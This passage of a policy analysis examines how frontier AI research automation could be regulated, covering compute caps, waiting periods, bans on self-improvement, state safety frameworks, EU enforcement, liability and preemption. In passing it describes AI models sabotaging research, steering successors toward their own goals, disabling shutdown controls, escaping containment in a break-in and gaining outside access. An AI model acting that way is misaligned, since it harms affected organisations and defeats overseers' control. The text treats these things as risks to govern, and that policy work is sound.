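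Limits on computing power are easier to apply because they don't require anyone to judge safety. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. Leicht notes that the idea also appeals to people who worry less about catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers, and the investor David Sacks, who is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, favours using more of it for products.

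elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, tentatively rate caps as equal to or slightly better than rules requiring older models. If politics were no obstacle, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more lasting effects on how companies develop AI. One such benefit, according to Lifland and colleagues, is that it postpones the time when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals. This makes even a short wait somewhat more useful than the estimates of delay suggest, provided that the company uses the time to examine the model.

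### Proposed bans

Khanna's bill would prohibit recursive self-improvement and forbid a model to rewrite its own basic goals or the systems that contain it and shut it down. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and the new agency approved the activity. Stan had not seen the bill's text, so it is unclear which uses of coding agents Khanna would count as self-improvement. The rule against rewriting goals and controls is much easier to apply, because an agent that disables its own shutdown control clearly violates it, whoever wrote the rest of the code.

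Because the ban ends with approval, it is a licensing system under which nothing can be approved until Congress has created and staffed an agency. This could take years, and a broadly defined ban would halt ordinary engineering in the meantime. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the ban to agents that change training code or launch large training runs without a person's approval, and by letting an existing body such as CAISI give temporary permission.

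In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would ban a result rather than a method, so companies could continue automating research. But officials would have to decide in advance which training run might produce superintelligence, since a ban that took effect only once it existed would be too late.

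Five days after Barrett's report, a group of heads of state published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, calling the statement the first recognition by heads of state that companies could not manage the risks alone. He wanted governments to go further and cited Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, who had urged countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. Türk's condition is stricter than Khanna's because an agency can issue a permit on a fixed date, but nobody knows when the research will be finished.

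Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Leicht also opposes stopping, but warns that politicians will use a blunt method, such as shutting down a company or telling chief executives that self-improvement is now illegal, if nobody prepares a better one before the public becomes alarmed. Fist and colleagues share this worry. Even people who hope never to use the definitions therefore have a good reason to settle them now.

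### Relabelled work and what verification could show

A company could avoid a waiting period by describing capability research as safety work, or by releasing a series of slightly improved models, none "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also use saved copies of a model still in training, because Anthropic's 14-day period begins only when training ends.

Better drafting would close some of these gaps. The rule that elifland and romeo describe compares a model with what the company had a fixed number of months earlier, so it would cover a hundred small steps as well as one large one. A law could cover saved copies by applying the restriction from the start of training until the wait ended. Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from safety work. A company would then gain little by hiding capability research in its safety work,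 because competitors could read it. But the rule could also give useful methods to every other developer, and it would be unwise to publish work on security weaknesses that the company had not yet fixed.

Sales to customers create another gap in a waiting period. If Anthropic sold a new model during its 14-day wait, OpenAI could use it for AI research while Anthropic could not. elifland and romeo distinguish restrictions on internal use from uniform restrictions that also cover outside users. A legal waiting period would work better if it covered AI research at every frontier developer, but Anthropic would then have to detect when a customer was using its model for that research.

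With good records, an auditor could verify which model handled each task and when, whether staff had access to it, and how much computing power each project used. A project's purpose would be much harder to verify. If an agent spent a week making training more stable, an auditor could not tell from its logs whether the aim was safety, capability or both. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. Their categories include the share of customer use that a company trains on, which makes it harder to disguise training data as customer service. Leicht, however, thinks resource limits would be fairly easy to game.

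For now, the most enforceable rule would probably be to deny a new model access to training code and to the systems that launch experiments, with logged exceptions for named safety projects. An embedded evaluator could check those permissions in a day and read a sample of the exceptions. The rule would not catch an employee who asked the model for research ideas and typed them in by hand, but it would stop the model from doing the work at scale.

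Checking foreign companies would require different methods, because they might not admit an auditor. Fist and colleagues recommend a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to build prototypes of verification technology and a fully verifiable data centre. Brakel also wants more investment in verification built into hardware, so that the US and China could check compliance with an agreement. Like power meters, these tools might eventually reveal a large training run abroad, but it would be much harder to use them to show which model had suggested the experiments.

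### Competition from China

If only American companies slow down, Chinese companies may catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a delay of 126 days, which would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead if Chinese companies kept going at the same speed.

Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured well. American companies could also use the slowdown to improve security, since a lead of several months is worth little if someone can quickly steal the model.

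In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the lead in months matters less than the American advantage in AI computing power, about nine to one. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The two figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power, since √3.5 is about 1.87. On that assumption, the American company could use only twice its competitor's computing power for research and still work about 1.4 times as fast, leaving more than 40% of its own computing power for safety and customers.

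This is a strong argument for capping research computing, but a weaker one for a waiting period. A company with more chips can run more copies of an old model, but that may not make up for a competitor's much better model. The argument also depends on export controls, since China could narrow the gap by obtaining more advanced chips, or by pooling chips in a way that American companies can't. Amodei therefore pairs his proposals with tighter export controls, and Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports for tightening them.

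Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, the US might slow down alone and keep some of its lead. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the lead, so China would have to slow down as well. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. A short waiting period is compatible with both views. It is a relatively small burden and gives companies practice, but it would not amount to the slowdown that either of them wants.

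### Lost benefits and protection for incumbents

Slower research could delay new medicines and other discoveries, and that delay would harm patients even if the danger turned out to be small. Fist and colleagues reply that restraining one kind of research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could use the freed computing power to apply the AI they already have. Parrack adds that careful development may even be faster in the end. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

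The benefits also depend on where companies find the computing power for extra safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, if full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers that chance to 51%. A 25% chance falls to 14%. Of the rules Gan tested that also reduced capability research, the best lowered the chance of catastrophe by at most one more percentage point.

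This challenges the case for slowing down, because in Gan's model more safety research provides most of the protection without changing when new capabilities arrive. It also conflicts with Fist and colleagues' wish to give customers more computing power. But the result depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which Gan had to assume. If safety researchers need months to understand each new model, extra chips won't replace those months.

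Whether restrictions favour the leading companies depends on the kind of restriction. Licences, audits and long safety arguments cost a large company proportionately less than a small one, and a regulator friendly to large companies could use them to keep newcomers out. Fist and colleagues would reject any system likely to concentrate power in a small group of companies. A waiting period that covers only models that advance the frontier favours smaller companies, because the leader has to wait while a company that only matches existing models can use its model immediately. It also gives the leader a reason to want the same wait for its closest competitors.

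Parekh reports that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Khanna says he based his bill on conversations with safety nonprofits, not on what AI executives asked for. His proposed agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which should spare smaller companies most of the burden. Smaller companies would still need licences as they approached the frontier, but the agency could make licensing easier for them by publishing its standards and setting a deadline for its decisions.

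## Penalties, liability and other means of enforcement

Licences and waiting periods for frontier development are still proposals, but California already requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. In each state, the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own commitments, though state officials don't decide how safe a model must be. This approach makes a previously voluntary document enforceable without requiring a legislature to write technical standards, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

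### What counts as a breach

Under the penalty clause reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer can owe a penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, report a critical incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. New York lists the same violations.

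Suppose a company's framework promises to test each new model for sabotage before more than 100 people use it. If the company gives a model to 500 employees in March and doesn't test it until June, it breaks the law in March, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If the framework had promised tests "where appropriate", the attorney general would have to prove that a test was appropriate in this case, which is much harder.

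Both states list ten topics that a framework must cover, including internal use, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors. Leaving one out would be a breach. But California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each topic, so an honest description of a weak approach would probably be enough. The amended text published by the New York State Senate requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. New York's Department of Financial Services, which has broad rulemaking authority according to Davis Wright Tremaine, could specify how much detail is required.

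As the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed, a company may choose the reading of its framework that requires fewer safeguards. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. The exception might therefore cover OpenAI's public statements about its compliance, but a court would still have to decide what the framework required.

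Every frontier developer in California and New York must report critical incidents, but the penalty clauses in both states' laws apply only to large ones, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could hide an incident without risking these fines. California's attorney general might still be able to sue it under the state's general law against unlawful business practices.

### Whether a company can weaken its text

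Both states let developers change their frameworks at any time, so a company can usually get out of a commitment by deleting it before breaking it. After a material change, a large developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but no official has to approve either. Changing the framework shouldn't excuse an earlier breach, and a dishonest justification could itself be an illegal misleading statement.

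It is unclear which version of the framework applies during those 30 days. Suppose managers drop the sabotage test on May 1, give an untested model to the whole staff on May 10, and publish the change on May 31. On May 10, the company's website would still have listed the test as required. The attorney general could argue that only a published framework counts, and the company could reply that the law gave it until May 31 to publish the change. Legislators could settle this by making a weaker promise take effect only 30 days after publication, which would also give employees and officials time to object.

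A company can also keep its strongest promises in a document separate from its compliance framework, as Anthropic does. SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, to include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But the act requires only "a" framework, so Anthropic could say that its separate compliance document is the binding one. The act's broader rule against misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general could therefore still sue if Anthropic claimed to follow its scaling policy and secretly didn't, but openly withdrawing the policy would probably not be a violation.

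The hybrid is therefore good at catching companies that break their own commitments but does little about low standards, and a company with a detailed framework runs more legal risk than one with a vague framework. The EU partly addresses this. Companies that sign its Code of Practice also write their own frameworks, but the AI Act separately requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a company whose framework is too weak can be in breach even if it follows that framework.

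### The state enforcers

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the Office of Emergency Services can't fine anyone. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but the act doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company uses an untested model for 30 days, a court could find one violation or 30, so the maximum might be $1 million or $30 million. The best-known accusation under the act still concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, and the attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

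Employees have a stronger remedy against retaliation. A covered employee who sues can ask the court to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and if the employee wins, the court can make the company pay their legal fees.

New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million. After a hearing, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can also fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. The duty to file before developing a model resembles a licensing requirement, but the office has no stated power to reject a complete filing or halt a training run.

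In other ways New York will be better equipped than California. Large developers will share the office's running costs, so it won't depend entirely on the state budget for staff. The office also has clear authority to send summaries of internal-use risk to the attorney general. Nobody can bring a case under the act until it takes effect in January.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has had much stronger powers since August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office uses them in stages. It starts by demanding documents and information from the developer. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code. It can then order the company to comply, to reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, to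 restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also accept commitments offered by the company in place of further action and make them legally binding.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* has the same 3% limit for these offences. This limit matters for internal models because OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in the EU, so the office can question them as providers. It could fine them heavily for a misleading answer, even while it is disputed whether the Act covers a particular experiment.

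The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response, and it must take into account any commitments made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

So far the AI Office has only asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but gives the date as September 1. In October, the office questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations.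 It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The central legal question is whether the Act's research exemption applies, because both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission takes that position and the courts agree, the Act will cover far more of the development stage than its wording clearly does.

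In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These threats are powerful against a product on sale but have little effect on a model that only employees use, because there is nothing to recall. For such a model, the office would have to rely on fines and on orders to reduce the risk, if the Act covers it at all.

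The office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while a report cited by Christoph recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Cases can be slow even with more staff. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. A frontier developer could train several new models in that time. The office is at least following the automation of AI research, which it included in a technology review presented to its advisory forum in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

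### How much the fines would hurt

A company with revenue of $10 billion a quarter takes in about $76,000 a minute. The table shows how long it would take for that revenue to equal each maximum penalty. The last row shows the penalty in a bill that Senators Schatz and Warner introduced in September 2026, which would also create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Time needed to earn it |
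|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million each | 39 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, missing disclosure | $1,000 a day | Less than a second for each day |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover, here $1.2 billion | 11 days |
| Schatz-Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | About 3 minutes for each day |

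California would need to prove 1,200 separate violations to reach the EU's maximum fine. Even New York's original $30 million limit was less than seven hours of revenue.

These comparisons overstate how easily a company could ignore a fine, because revenue isn't profit and a lawsuit can also alarm customers, force the company to hand over internal documents and give private plaintiffs useful evidence. But the fine alone would rarely change a decision about a major model. If following the framework delayed a launch by one day and cost the company a tenth of that day's revenue, it would lose about $11 million, so a company that looked only at the money would rather risk a $1 million fine.

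The European fine is large enough to change some decisions about whether to delay or pause. A company that expects a 50% chance of the maximum fine faces an expected cost of $600 million, or five and a half days of revenue. It might accept a week's delay to avoid that, but probably not a six-month pause while a rival overtook it. For the most serious violations, the power to stop the activity matters more than the size of the fine, and neither state's act gives an official the power to stop an internal training run.

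### Negligence and product liability

People who suffer harm can sue under ordinary law, even if no legislature has passed rules for AI. In a negligence case, they must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss. They don't have to show that anyone intended the harm, which is useful when an autonomous agent caused it.

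The Hugging Face break-in happened after OpenAI deliberately ran its models with reduced safeguards and its containment failed. In a negligence case, Hugging Face could argue that a careful company would have isolated the models better. OpenAI could reply that nobody had foreseen such an attack, but that defence will be weaker for the next company, because the whole industry now knows it can happen. A bigger obstacle is that American courts often reject negligence claims for financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach, when there is no injury or physical damage.

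Product liability can be easier to prove, because a plaintiff may only have to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, not that anyone was careless. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and applies to products sold or first used after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company like Hugging Face couldn't. Product liability also fits a finished model sold to a customer better than an internal model that escapes during an experiment.

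Amodei argues that developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI laws should not excuse them. He also rejects the idea that liability alone can ensure safety, in the essay as quoted by Mowshowitz, who agrees because the incentives are not aligned. OpenAI's June plan for a federal law would also keep liability for severe harms without a blanket exemption, but Khan notes that the plan reduces this to a single principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard.

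Liability works badly for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs an experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $500 million. The company would therefore lose money by spending $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent $5 billion of expected damage. A law could narrow the gap by requiring insurance, as the US does for nuclear plants, but an insurer would need some way to estimate the risk and would also run out of money in a large enough disaster.

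Courts award damages only after someone has been harmed. The prospect of paying can make a company more careful beforehand, but mostly about moderate accidents it could survive. Liability is therefore better suited to another break-in than to runaway self-improvement.

### Public promises and government contracts

A false promise can be illegal before anyone is injured. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long used this power to enforce the privacy policies that companies write for themselves. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 by accepting an order about its future conduct, with no fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year.

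States can also use their general laws on deceptive business practices. California's allow only $2,500 per violation, but Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million in a case over pelvic implants because the courts counted misleading communications as separate violations. California's attorney general might therefore obtain more from a developer that repeatedly misled customers about safety than from one that broke its SB 53 framework once.

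The White House Accord has no legal force of its own, but a company that publicly said it followed the accord and didn't might face a deception claim. So might a company that broke promises about its internal research, if customers relied on them. A company can avoid this risk by saying nothing, so deception law works best alongside a duty to disclose.

Investors can also bring claims under American securities law, which makes a company that sells shares to the public liable for materially false statements in its registration documents, even if it didn't intend to mislead anyone. This may help explain why Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. SB 53 doesn't count a fall in share value as property damage, but securities law is designed to compensate for such losses. The share sale raised over $81 billion, so the potential claims are far larger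 than a state fine. However, they protect shareholders, not the people a model might harm, and an investor would have to connect the false statement to a loss.

Government purchasing can influence a developer even earlier. An agency can refuse to buy from a company until the company lets evaluators examine its internal models, without a legislature having to decide whether those models count as deployed. OpenAI's June plan includes such a "procurement gate", but Khan points out that it relies on evaluation methods and reports that don't exist yet. If a company lied to get paid under a contract, the False Claims Act could make it pay three times the government's loss. The act also lets an employee on any team sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

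Procurement fails as a means of enforcement if the company doesn't need the contract or the government can't do without the model. It can also weaken state law. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a contract that required secrecy about a military model might prevent the developer from publishing part of its framework.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

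On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's law on unfair business practices. They asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, November 2026).

If the nonprofits won, the court could act before any harm occurred, and its order could cover training and internal use as well as sales. But a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice being challenged. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice, which may help the nonprofits. They must also persuade a judge that developing a frontier model is unfair even when the company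 obeys SB 53. The companies can argue that the legislature chose to regulate the activity rather than prohibit it when it passed that act.

The judge would also have to specify which work must stop. An order against "the most advanced models" would be hard to define for the same reasons as a ban on self-improvement, and there would be no specialised agency to revise it as the technology changed. A narrower order would be easier to write, to enforce and to justify with evidence about the company's conduct. After a serious escape, for example, the judge could bar the company from giving agents unreviewed access to training code.

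### Whether federal law should override the states

Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject altogether. If Congress hasn't specified in a statute whether state law is preempted, courts usually ask whether a company can obey both laws and whether the state law obstructs the federal one. A company could meet both a federal 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline by reporting within 72 hours, so both deadlines would probably remain in force.

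Supporters of preemption argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. President Trump supports preemption, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would need an act of Congress or a successful court case to remove SB 53.

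OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then stop states from regulating the same risks. Khan objects mainly to the timing. Congress could cancel the state laws on the day a bill took effect, while CAISI might need years to develop the tests that the federal system relies on. If that took from 2027 to 2029, developers could have fewer enforceable duties than they have now for two years, while research was rapidly being automated. Khan also expects years of litigation over OpenAI's phrase "the same frontier safety risks" unless Congress defines it precisely.

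Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz would let federal law override state law on ordinary matters such as labelling AI-generated content, deepfakes and child safety, but on frontier safety he would limit this to the specific subjects that federal law already covers. This is the safer approach while federal institutions are so weak, because a state attorney general could still bring a case if political pressure stopped CAISI from acting.

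The FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create federal reporting duties much like California's, is still a proposal. Its effect on the states would depend on the preemption wording in any version Congress passed. If it expressly replaced state rules on frontier safety, developers might no longer have an enforceable duty to follow their own frameworks, and their reporting duties might change little except that reports would go to the federal government. If it set only a minimum, the state duties could continue alongside it.

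SB 53 already offers a compromise by letting developers follow a federal standard for incident reports. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard also violates the state act, so California could seek a penalty even if the federal government did not act. New York has a similar arrangement and would also require the developer to send it copies of the federal reports. Congress could apply the same principle more widely and let each state rule lapse only once its federal replacement was working.

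### The levers side by side

| Lever | Stage it reaches | What someone must see | Who acts | Sanction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing at release | Shortly before or after release | The finished model | CAISI or AISI | None under the voluntary agreements | Comes after months of internal use |
| Voluntary framework | Any stage the company includes | The company's own tests | The company | Bad publicity | The company can rewrite it |
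| Binding framework | Training, internal use and release | What the company promised and what it did | State attorneys general | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Safest for companies that promise little |
| Incident and internal-use reports | Mostly internal use and release | The company's account of events | State agencies, then attorneys general | The same state fines | The company judges what it must report |
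| Government inspection | Training and internal use | Logs, permissions and test records | A future inspectorate | Would depend on the law | Few qualified inspectors |
| Embedded evaluators | Mainly internal use | Internal data, tools and staff | METR and other outside groups | Publicity | The company can end their access |
| Licence or approval | Before training, internal use or release | Safety plans, then the model | A proposed federal agency | Refusal of permission | No agreed proof of safety |
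| Waiting period | Internal use after training | Which model did which work | The company now, an agency if it becomes law | None yet | Research continues with older models |
| EU AI Office powers | Release, and arguably internal use | Documents, the model and its source code | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover, and orders to change or withdraw a model | Small staff and uncertain reach before release |
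| Negligence and product liability | Any stage, but only after harm | What caused the harm | Injured people and the courts | Damages | Too late for a catastrophe |
| Deception and securities claims | Any stage the company makes claims about | The gap between its statements and its conduct | FTC, states and investors | Orders, penalties or damages | Little effect on a company that stays silent |
| Government purchasing | Any stage the contract covers | Whatever the buyer demands | The buying agency | Loss of the contract | The government may need the model |
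| Lawsuit to halt development | Training, internal use and release | Evidence that the practice is unfair | Nonprofits and the courts | Court order to stop | Untested legal argument |
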